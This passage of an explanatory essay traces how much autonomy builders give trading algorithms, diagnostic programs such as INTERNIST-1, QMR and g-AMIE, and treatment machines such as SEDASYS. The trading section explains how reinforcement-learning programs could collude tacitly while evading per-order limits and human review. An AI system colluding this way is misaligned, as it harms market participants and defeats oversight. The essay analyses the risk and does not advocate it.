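On any single day, a program makes more by being aggressive, whatever the other does. But suppose each program has learned to respond to aggression by being aggressive from then on. If γ is the weight on later rewards, as it was for OBELIX, two programs that stay gentle can each expect a total of

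$$\frac{10}{1-\gamma}$$

A program that breaks the pattern makes $15 once and $6 a day afterwards:

$$15 + \frac{6\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, trading gently is worth $100 and breaking the pattern is worth $69. Trading gently is the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.56. Nobody has told the programs to cooperate, and they haven't exchanged messages. Each only needs to remember how the other behaved. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links memory to outcomes of this kind among programs that execute large orders.

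The calculation shows that collusion can be stable, but not that programs will learn to collude. Programs can learn each other's habits much more easily in a simulation with only a few similar programs. Real markets have many more traders, who come and go, and a program may not be able to tell who pushed up the price.

If the algorithms did collude, a pre-trade limit probably wouldn't catch it, because every order could be small and reasonably priced. Human approval wouldn't help much either, since a person reviewing a single order would see nothing wrong. Regulators would need to look for patterns across firms and over time.

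Hand-written actions reduce the risk. A model trained only to predict prices gets no reward for influencing a competitor, unlike a program that learns which orders make the most money. The AFM didn't find tacit collusion in the programs it studied, and gave their design as the reason. But it found that other traders could manipulate the programs. The models rely heavily on the list of outstanding orders, so a dishonest trader could change their predictions by placing orders it intends to cancel, then profit from how the programs react.

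Programs can also cause trouble without cooperating if many firms' models respond to the same signal. They may all sell at once and push the price down much further than any one of them would alone. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify market swings in this way, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

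### Language models as traders

Financial firms have quickly adopted language-model agents but have been slow to let them trade. The 2026 edition of the British survey found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within the next year. About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they reported their own practices, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The 2% can't be compared directly with the 2% from 2024, which was a share of AI uses rather than of firms.

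凤凰网 also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself. This seems to conflict with JPMorgan's learned system for placing orders, but the bank probably distinguishes between choosing what to buy or sell and working out how to carry out an order somebody has already approved. Placing an order badly may cost a client a few cents a share, while choosing the wrong investment can lose a large part of the client's money.

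These firms have started with tight limits on language models, and there is no record of them giving the models control over trading and then taking it away. Their caution shows that access to a capable model hasn't persuaded them to let it make trading decisions.

Since 2025, a few less cautious start-ups have given language models small accounts of real money to trade with in public. The size of the account limits the possible losses, provided the model can't borrow more, but these trials are a weak test of skill. If an account's value typically moves by 3% a day, luck alone would typically move it by about 13% over 20 trading days, so a model that finishes 10% ahead may have no skill. To tell skill from luck, the trials would have to run for much longer or include many independent accounts.

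Some quantitative hedge funds go further than any of these firms and forbid staff to override the trading model. This is the clearest exception in finance to the idea that builders prefer to keep a person in charge of each decision. The rule makes sense if the model has a small average advantage across a very large number of trades. Staff are most tempted to intervene when a trade looks strange, but the model may be valuable precisely because it finds trades that people would reject. Bacoyannis and colleagues note that nobody can be sure whether a trade was good until well afterward, so a few successful interventions don't prove that people should intervene more often.

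A fund that bans staff from second-guessing a model that is working as designed can still limit the size of the model's positions and switch it off if the software breaks. Knight's staff needed a way to stop a malfunctioning program. But it may be hard, for a while, to tell whether a model has stopped working or is a good model having a bad month.

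## Computer diagnosis, from INTERNIST-1 to a toolkit for doctors

A hospital can't easily forbid its doctors to overrule a diagnostic program, because a licensed professional has to answer for each patient's diagnosis and treatment. Builders of diagnostic programs therefore have to decide how to divide the work on a case between the program and the doctor. In the 1980s, a team at the University of Pittsburgh changed the division it had used in the 1970s, and its members wrote down why.

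Jack Myers, who started the project, had chaired the university's department of medicine until 1970, and other doctors brought him their most puzzling cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers gives two reasons for turning to computers. Internal medicine had become too large for one person to know, and busy doctors often failed to think of an unusual disease even when they knew the facts that pointed to it.

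### A program that reasoned from causes

Myers worked with Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew no medicine. Pople had him talk through dozens of published cases and explain at each step what a finding meant and why he was considering a particular disease. Pople then wrote a program to imitate him, which some people jokingly called "Jack in the box".

This first program reasoned about how diseases cause symptoms. For example, a blocked bile duct keeps bile out of the gut, so a pigment builds up in the blood and turns the skin yellow. Given a patient with yellow skin, a program of this kind works backwards through such chains of causes and looks for one explanation for all the patient's symptoms.

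The team dropped the search for a single explanation of a patient's findings after a year. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973 and later led its redesign, writes in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If each finding could have three causes, ten findings would have about 59,000 possible combinations of causes, and twenty would have about 3.5 billion. The search never settled if the patient had two unrelated diseases or one finding that no disease explained.

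The replacement, INTERNIST-1, used a much simpler method because computers couldn't handle the earlier way of reasoning. It still ran the whole consultation, so the doctor had no more control than before.

### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

INTERNIST-1 compared the patient's findings with a stored profile of each disease, using three numbers:

- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests the disease.
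- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- Import, from 1 to 5, is how much a finding needs explaining, whatever the patient turns out to have.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, published the points that went with each number.

| Number | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
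|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has been drinking, and has jaundice, a fever, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and a massively enlarged spleen, but hasn't been vomiting. One candidate is alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. In its published profile, recent drinking and the blood vessels each have an evoking strength of 2, jaundice has 1 and fever has 0. Vomiting has a frequency of 4, so its absence counts against the disease. The spleen isn't in the profile at all, and Myers gives a massively enlarged spleen an import of 5. The score is

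$$10 + 10 + 4 + 1 - 15 - 40 = -30$$

A negative score didn't rule a disease out, because only the gap between competing diseases mattered. INTERNIST-1 concluded a diagnosis when the leading disease scored at least 90 points more than its nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease by itself. A disease that explained the spleen finding would avoid the 40-point penalty and might easily outscore alcoholic hepatitis.

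The program also had to work out which diseases were competing. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Two liver diseases that both explain the jaundice and the fever would usually compete. A liver disease and arthritis in the knee wouldn't, since each explains something the other can't, and the patient may well have both.

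If no disease was far enough ahead for a diagnosis, INTERNIST-1 asked questions. If the leading disease was 46 to 89 points ahead, it asked about findings that would confirm that disease. If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top, it asked about findings that nearly always accompany them, since a "no" could eliminate several. If two to four were that close, it asked questions that would separate them. After concluding a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, giving bonus points to related diseases. This way it could diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it couldn't withdraw a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it.

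The doctor began a session by typing in the findings in the program's exact wording, such as "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT", and then typed "GO". The program then chose what to ask and determined when it had enough information. People had written the scoring rules and the profiles, but not the order of questions for each patient. By the five questions about autonomy, INTERNIST-1 chose the steps, learned nothing by itself and had no power to act, so it could not order a test or prescribe a drug.

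### The 1982 test

Miller, Pople and Myers tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, a year whose cases they hadn't used during development. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses. Each case came with the opinion of the doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, the opinion of an expert who discussed it for the journal, and a confirmed answer.

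| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 58% of the diagnoses, compared with 65% for the hospital doctors and 81% for the discussants. The program worked by adding up points, yet it came close to the hospital doctors and named slightly fewer diseases that the patients didn't have.

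The comparison favoured the program, though, because the team had looked at 42 cases and kept only those in which every major diagnosis was already in the knowledge base. That was reasonable for testing the scoring method, but a doctor can't check beforehand that a patient's disease is included. The team estimated that the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

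Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 wasn't reliable enough for use on patients. Its most common fault, which accounted for six errors, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, brain dysfunction caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. But low potassium can help trigger that condition, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium.

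It also counted some evidence twice. People with a raised level of a certain bile pigment in the blood usually have it in their urine too. Each finding added 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, although the second provides little new evidence once the first is known.

To correct such mistakes, the program needed some of the knowledge about causes that the team had removed in 1972. Pople set out to build a successor, CADUCEUS, with a richer model of how diseases develop. Myers soon became frustrated with the work it required, because published cases rarely described the severity or timing of an illness consistently. According to Miller, Myers said he had already spent a person-decade on the existing knowledge base and didn't have a person-century left for the new one.

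### From oracle to toolkit

Miller and Myers kept the knowledge base and changed what doctors did with it. A consultation with INTERNIST-1 typically took 60 to 90 minutes, because somebody had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in and watch the program work through it. Doctors also needed access to a computer at Stanford University. The team had also realised that even in a difficult case, few doctors needed a program to do all their thinking for them.

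Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, ran on a personal computer and answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. It worked at three levels:

1. As an electronic textbook, it displayed parts of the knowledge base. A doctor could ask which diseases resemble acute gout, or which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus.
2. As a limited consultant, it combined a few facts. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red blood cells, it produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities, headed by an infection of the heart called subacute bacterial endocarditis.
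3. As a full consultant, it could still analyse a whole case as INTERNIST-1 had.

Doctors could also propose a diagnosis and have QMR criticise it. The program listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the ones it should have produced but hadn't, and the ones worth checking next. This reversed the roles in an INTERNIST-1 session, since the doctor suggested the diagnosis and the program supplied the evidence for and against it.

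Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that few doctors had accepted diagnostic programs partly because early developers had been too ambitious. Under the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor brought a case to the program, answered its questions and received its diagnosis. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed with their two main objections, that the model wasted doctors' skill at observing patients and gave them too little control over how to use the program's knowledge.

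Appendicitis shows what could be lost by leaving the doctor out. The pain often starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen some hours later, and is followed by a fever. Miller points out that INTERNIST-1 could record whether the pain was acute or chronic, but not the order of events. Its record of a patient with Crohn's disease, a long-lasting inflammation of the bowel, might therefore be almost the same as its record of one with appendicitis. A doctor directing the reasoning can use the order of events even though the program could not represent it.

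By 2002, Miller was calling the doctor the system's "pilot". In *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (2002), he argues that researchers should test a doctor and a program working together, not the program alone. A program with mediocre scores when tested alone could be very useful if it reminded doctors of diseases they tend to forget.

QMR meets the test for a retreat. The team had already built the more autonomous system and could have kept offering it alone, but instead made the full consultation one of several tools. A company began selling QMR in the early 1990s. Miller was writing about the problems of consultant programs as early as 1984, around the time of the redesign, so the evidence for the team's reasons doesn't rest only on his recollections in 2010.

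Of the five questions, the change affected only who chooses the steps. The Pittsburgh team took control of the reasoning away from a program that had only ever given advice. Neither it nor its successor had authority to treat anyone, unlike devices that deliver drugs themselves.

Giving doctors more control didn't make QMR a lasting success. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 nobody was selling it. Miller suspects the training was inadequate. At the team's demonstrations, physicians expected functions that QMR didn't have and overlooked ones it did. Even very capable doctors couldn't use it productively after an hour's lecture. They needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

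Accuracy may also have been a problem. In *Health, Digital Health and Decision Support*, Lovis describes a test of QMR and three rival systems on 105 cases. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and on average the systems proposed well under half of the diagnoses that experts considered relevant.

Miller acknowledged in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems* (1994) that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use. The programs that spread were mostly narrow, such as those that interpret heart tracings. Others gave doctors advice during work they were already doing. In a 1976 trial that Miller cites, nine physicians responded to 51% of the events that called for action when they received computer reminders, and to 22% when they didn't. Miller later helped Vanderbilt University build WizOrder, which offered advice as doctors ordered drugs and tests. By 2002,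 it covered 625 of the hospital's 650 beds. Doctors had to enter those orders anyway, so getting the advice took far less extra work than consulting INTERNIST-1.

### AMIE, with a doctor at the end

Language models can read ordinary sentences and interview patients, which removes much of the typing that made INTERNIST-1 slow. In earlier experiments, one such system, Google's AMIE, held simulated consultations and produced diagnoses and treatment plans. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a version called g-AMIE that is not allowed to give a patient individual medical advice until a physician has reviewed the advice.

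The system has three parts, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The first interviews the patient by text. It takes a history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to narrow the list, and summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. The second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation, making up to three attempts. The third writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician can read the whole conversation, edit the note and the message, and send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

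Google tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor also consulted two groups of clinicians under the same ban on giving advice, one of early-career doctors and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing whether g-AMIE or a person had done the interview.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
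|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message to patient accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

The clinicians probably do better in ordinary practice. They don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinion, and Vedadi and colleagues concede that the study likely underestimates the clinicians' abilities. The check on replies was also imperfect, since raters found some individualized advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 interviews.

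Independent raters judged that the physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But if most edits don't help, the main benefit of the approval step may be that someone accountable has seen the case.

In one respect, g-AMIE is closer to INTERNIST-1 than to QMR, because the program directs the interview and the reasoning and proposes an answer, which the doctor accepts or changes at the end. Google added this approval step, and says the program withholds its advice until then because diagnosing and treating individual patients is a regulated activity for licensed professionals. Both versions were research systems, so Google was not pulling back a product already on sale.

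### What greater accuracy changes

INTERNIST-1 did worse than the hospital doctors on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of cases from the same journal. The 21 generalist physicians in that test scored 19.9%, but they weren't allowed to consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack noted in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

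Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a fairer test, in which the physicians had reference materials. The system and the physicians both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the journal, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

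These results considerably weaken one of the Pittsburgh team's reasons, Miller's belief that doctors rarely needed a system to take over the whole case. If generalists with reference books get nearly two-thirds of very hard cases wrong, many generalists would benefit from handing over more than a single question.

The results also make it harder for a reviewer to improve on the program. Suppose the program is right in a share *r* of cases, and the doctor wrongly changes a share *s* of its correct answers. To raise the overall accuracy, the doctor has to correct a share *f* of its mistakes, where

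$$f > \frac{s\,r}{1-r}$$

If a doctor wrongly overrides one in ten of a program's correct answers, the doctor has to correct enough of its mistakes to make up for this. That means correcting 14% of the mistakes when the program is right 58% of the time, but 49% when it is right 83% of the time. The hedge funds that forbid staff to override their models rely on a similar argument.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in medicine they aren't. A doctor who gets a few minor diagnoses wrong but stops one fatal treatment has done more good than harm. Doctors could also make better use of a program's advice than just accepting or rejecting its final answer. Miller had this in mind when he asked for tests of the doctor and the program together.

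Miller and Masarie's point about observation depends on how the program gets its information. In a simulated case, the answers come from a record that other doctors have already compiled. On a ward, somebody has to notice that the patient is more breathless than yesterday, or that the patient's account has changed since the morning. Even a very accurate program depends on those observations, but it could collect more of them itself, as g-AMIE does. In the g-AMIE study, the program asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians did.

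Accuracy has much less effect on who is responsible for a mistake. A program that is right in 83% of very hard cases is still wrong in about one in six, and a patient harmed by a mistake will want to know who was responsible.

### How US law rewards restraint

In the United States, a company has a legal reason to leave the decision to the doctor. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, which spares its maker the FDA's requirements for devices. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 2026. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

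1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic test, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she doesn't mainly rely on them.

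A list of possible diagnoses meets the third condition, but a single definite answer generally doesn't. When only one option is clinically appropriate, however, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer, as long as it meets the other three conditions. For example, a program may use symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided that a professional reviews and finalises it.

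Urgency can also turn the same calculation into a device. The exception can cover a program that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It doesn't cover a program that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because the doctor may not have time to think independently. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this consideration from the third condition to the fourth but still hasn't defined "time-critical".

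If QMR were new today, its ranked lists, with the findings for and against a diagnosis, would fit these conditions fairly well. INTERNIST-1 would fit them less well, because it produced conclusions with poor explanations. A company choosing between the two designs would therefore have a regulatory reason to prefer QMR's, in addition to the practical reasons Miller had for the change. But a program that reads a scan is a device however modestly it presents its findings, and a version of AMIE that gave its diagnosis directly to patients couldn't use the exclusion, which covers only software for professionals.

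The fourth condition requires that the software be intended to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, but doctors may not do so. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by providing a plain-language account of how they built and tested the algorithm, along with the relevant facts about the patient and a note of any that are missing. A doctor can check a language model's suggestion against those facts even if they can't follow the model's computation. The edits to g-AMIE's notes show that a doctor who has everything needed for a review can still make the diagnosis worse.

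The FDA is still working out its approach to software built on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use the technology. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA would assess risk under the paper's approach by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports that approach but wants the agency to refine it. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

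Doctors' and hospitals' groups are lobbying the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. At present, a company can leave the final decision, and much of the blame, to the doctor who signs. If the blame moved to the company, requiring a doctor's approval would protect it less, and it would have to decide whether its system was accurate enough to work without that approval.

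## Machines that give treatment without waiting for a doctor

A doctor has time to review a diagnosis before signing it, but a sedated patient who stops breathing needs help within a minute or two. Some machines therefore change a treatment without waiting for approval and alert somebody at the same time. SEDASYS, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, did this for people having bowel and stomach examinations, and automated insulin pumps do it day and night for people with diabetes. The AI Clinician, a research program that learned to treat sepsis from hospital records, could in principle control a drip in the same way, but its builders proposed that it give advice instead.

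| System | Measures | Decides | May do alone | Leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDASYS | Oxygen, breathing, pulse, blood pressure, response to prompts | Whether sedation is getting too deep | Reduce or stop the drug, give more oxygen | Setting and raising the dose |
| AI Clinician | 48 items from the patient's record | Doses of two treatments for the next four hours | Nothing | Whether to follow the advice |
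| Early automated insulin pump | Glucose, every few minutes | How much background insulin to give | Raise, lower or stop background insulin, within limits | Doses for meals |

### SEDASYS could only turn the drug down

Propofol is an anaesthetic that acts and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing. Under its US label, only people trained in general anaesthesia may give it. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, built SEDASYS so that an ordinary endoscopy team of a doctor and a nurse could use propofol for light sedation.

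The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how the machine worked. If the doctor enters a rate of 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute for an 80-kilogram patient, or 4 milligrams a minute, the machine calculates a starting dose, delivers it over three minutes, and then continues at the entered rate. From time to time, a voice and a vibrating handset prompt the patient to squeeze the handset. A slow or missing response limits how far the team can raise the rate.

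If the patient's oxygen saturation drops below 96%, the machine raises the oxygen flow from 2 litres a minute to 8. At 92% it sounds a yellow alarm and suspends the propofol, then resumes it at a lower rate once the alarm clears. If the patient stops breathing or saturation falls much further, it sounds a red alarm and stops the drug until a clinician restarts it. When blood pressure drops, it only sounds an alarm, because the cause may be a reflex that reducing the propofol wouldn't correct.

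*Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* classifies SEDASYS as a closed loop, a controller that repeatedly measures, decides and acts without a person in between. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017), in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, reject that label because the machine could never increase the drug on its own. It was a closed loop only for reducing the drug. Even when a doctor asked for more, the machine enforced a three-minute wait between increases and a 90-second wait between extra doses.

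The accounts differ on whether the machine could block an extra dose during an alarm. According to the FDA, the clinician got a warning but could go ahead. Lin and colleagues write that low oxygen and unresponsiveness blocked the dose.

### The trial and the FDA's objections

Ethicon tested SEDASYS on 1,000 patients at eight sites in 2007. Half got propofol from the machine, and half got the usual combination of midazolam and an opioid from a nurse. The main measure combined how long a patient's oxygen stayed below 90% with how far below it went, so 20 seconds at 85% would score about 100.

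| Result | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

The difference for upper endoscopy, an examination of the gullet and stomach, could easily have been due to chance. The colonoscopy result was much stronger, but it doesn't show that automatic dosing was responsible. The two groups got different drugs, and propofol wears off faster whether a machine or a person gives it. Everyone received at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute, but only SEDASYS raised the flow automatically, which may explain part of its better score.

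The last row worried the FDA most. The evidence of extra risk was weak, since a gap that large would turn up about 8% of the time even if the two methods were equally likely to sedate people too deeply. But the machine was meant for teams who weren't trained to rescue an over-sedated patient, and Ethicon hadn't tested whether its training programme would prepare them.

An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions in May 2009. But the FDA rejected the machine in 2010, after anaesthesiologists' groups had raised safety concerns (Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*). The American Society of Anesthesiologists had objected that there was too little safety data and that the machine couldn't prevent or manage loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted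 Anesthesia Device*). Ethicon appealed, then dropped the appeal in December 2011 when the agency agreed to look again (FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011)).

In May 2013, the FDA approved SEDASYS to provide no more than moderate sedation during two kinds of examination, for adults who were healthy or only mildly ill. The starting rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. One team member had to manage the sedation and have no other duties, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site in case of emergency.

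Ethicon could get the last restriction removed by completing two studies. One was to follow 866 patients and check that staff responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure could keep the restriction in place. The other was to start with 7,430 patients and show that anaesthesia professionals had to step in for fewer than one in 1,000. The alarm study ended after 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

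### Why Johnson & Johnson gave up

Johnson & Johnson withdrew SEDASYS in March 2016. A spokesperson told Gapinski (*Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*) that the company wanted to invest in faster-growing products. It had recently announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business, and only a handful of facilities were using the machine. A recall in the FDA's most serious class, which ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* dates to May 2015, probably hurt the product too.

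Poor sales led to the withdrawal. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes them to opposition from anaesthesiologists, the small number of permitted procedures, and the rule that only a clinician could raise the dose. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* adds that the dosing schedule was too slow for quick stomach examinations and that moderate sedation left some patients and doctors dissatisfied.

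The machine worked well in at least one busy clinic. Lin and colleagues used it for 2,677 colonoscopies in Seattle between September 2014 and August 2015. Patients left the recovery room after 31 minutes on average, compared with 45.6 minutes the year before, and two briefly needed a mask to help them breathe. The clinic's nurses were nervous at first but became its strongest supporters. Several of the authors had consulted for SEDASYS, and the clinic sent sicker patients elsewhere, but these results make it unlikely that the machine was simply too limited to use.

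Money is a better explanation. Popular Science's *Anesthesiology robot gets put to sleep* puts the cost of SEDASYS at about $200 per procedure, against up to $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist. But much of that saving would go to patients and insurers, while the clinic had to buy the machine. Lin and colleagues write that American clinics had significant financial incentives to keep using anaesthesia professionals. The rule that an anaesthesia professional had to be on site also made it harder to save on staff.

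Autonomy played an indirect part in the withdrawal of SEDASYS. The FDA didn't trust the machine and a newly trained team to manage without an expert nearby, which weakened the business case. Some users wanted the machine to do more by itself, while anaesthesiologists wanted a trained person to do the job. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics describes the one-way control as a concession added to win approval. That would be a retreat from autonomy if Ethicon had first built a version that could raise the dose by itself, but the FDA's account of the trials mentions no such version. The withdrawal wasn't a retreat from autonomy either, because Johnson & Johnson left the market and didn't replace SEDASYS with something simpler.

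The Seattle clinic had no choice but to move to a less autonomous system. In late 2016, it began giving propofol through ordinary programmable pumps, with a nurse following the same dosing and safety rules. The first 200 or so cases went very well. But at the rate seen with SEDASYS, only about 0.15 patients in 200 would be expected to need a mask, so there were too few cases to show whether the automatic cut-off had been protecting anyone.

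### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a vein and, if blood pressure stays low, drugs called vasopressors that tighten the blood vessels. The right balance between the two is still disputed, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

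In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for a better balance. OBELIX, the box-pushing robot, could try a movement and see what happened, but nobody could let a program experiment on dying patients. This one learned instead from what doctors had already done.

The team took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions and used 80% of them for training. It cut up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 typical patient states. It also divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions. Then it counted how often a patient in state *s* who got treatment *a* moved to each other state *s′*. Survival for 90 days earned a reward of 100, and death a penalty of 100. The value of a treatment was

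$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

where *P* is the probability estimated from those counts, *r* is the reward and γ is the weight on later rewards. The program picked the treatment with the highest value in each state. Compared with the doctors, it generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. In a second set of records, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the program would have given them 30% of the time.

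To estimate how well the learned policy would work, the team used off-policy evaluation, which means judging one way of acting from records of another. Each patient *i* gets a weight:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here π is the probability that the program would have chosen the treatment the patient got at time *t*, and μ is the probability that doctors would have. If doctors chose a dose half the time and the program would always have given it, the patient's weight doubles at that step, and if the program would never have given it, the weight becomes zero. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' results.

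The team built 500 versions of the program and kept the one whose estimated score had the highest lower end of a 95% confidence range. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, this version's estimated score was 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the program's.

### How such a score can mislead

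These results quickly drew criticism, and the dispute is partly about mathematics that anyone can check. Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complained that large, complicated medical datasets let researchers make such claims with relatively little oversight. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded to the interest in their work with a more detailed account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

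A 72-hour stay has 18 blocks. If doctors pick the program's exact treatment 70% of the time, independently in each block, the chance that they match it throughout is 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16%, which leaves about 129 of the 79,073 patients. If they match it half the time, the expected number is less than one. Researchers can avoid weights of zero by letting the policy occasionally choose other treatments, but a few patients still dominate the average. Those patients may also be unusual, because someone who is mildly ill and never needs a vasopressor is both easy to match and likely to survive.

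Records can also omit the reason for a doctor's choice. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the data, but doctors at the bedside can see that 50 are getting worse. Whatever the dose, 40% of those 50 die, as do 10% of the others. Doctors give a high dose to 40 of the worsening patients and 10 of the stable ones, and a low dose to everyone else. The records then show 17 deaths among the 50 patients on the high dose and 8 among the 50 on the low dose. A program trained on them would wrongly learn that the low dose cuts the risk of death by about half. Komorowski and colleagues' program also had the opposite problem, because it used some laboratory results that doctors wouldn't have had in time.

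More records don't fix this, because they all lack the same information. A randomised trial would, by giving some patients the program's doses and comparing their outcomes with other patients'. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called for trials with live data.

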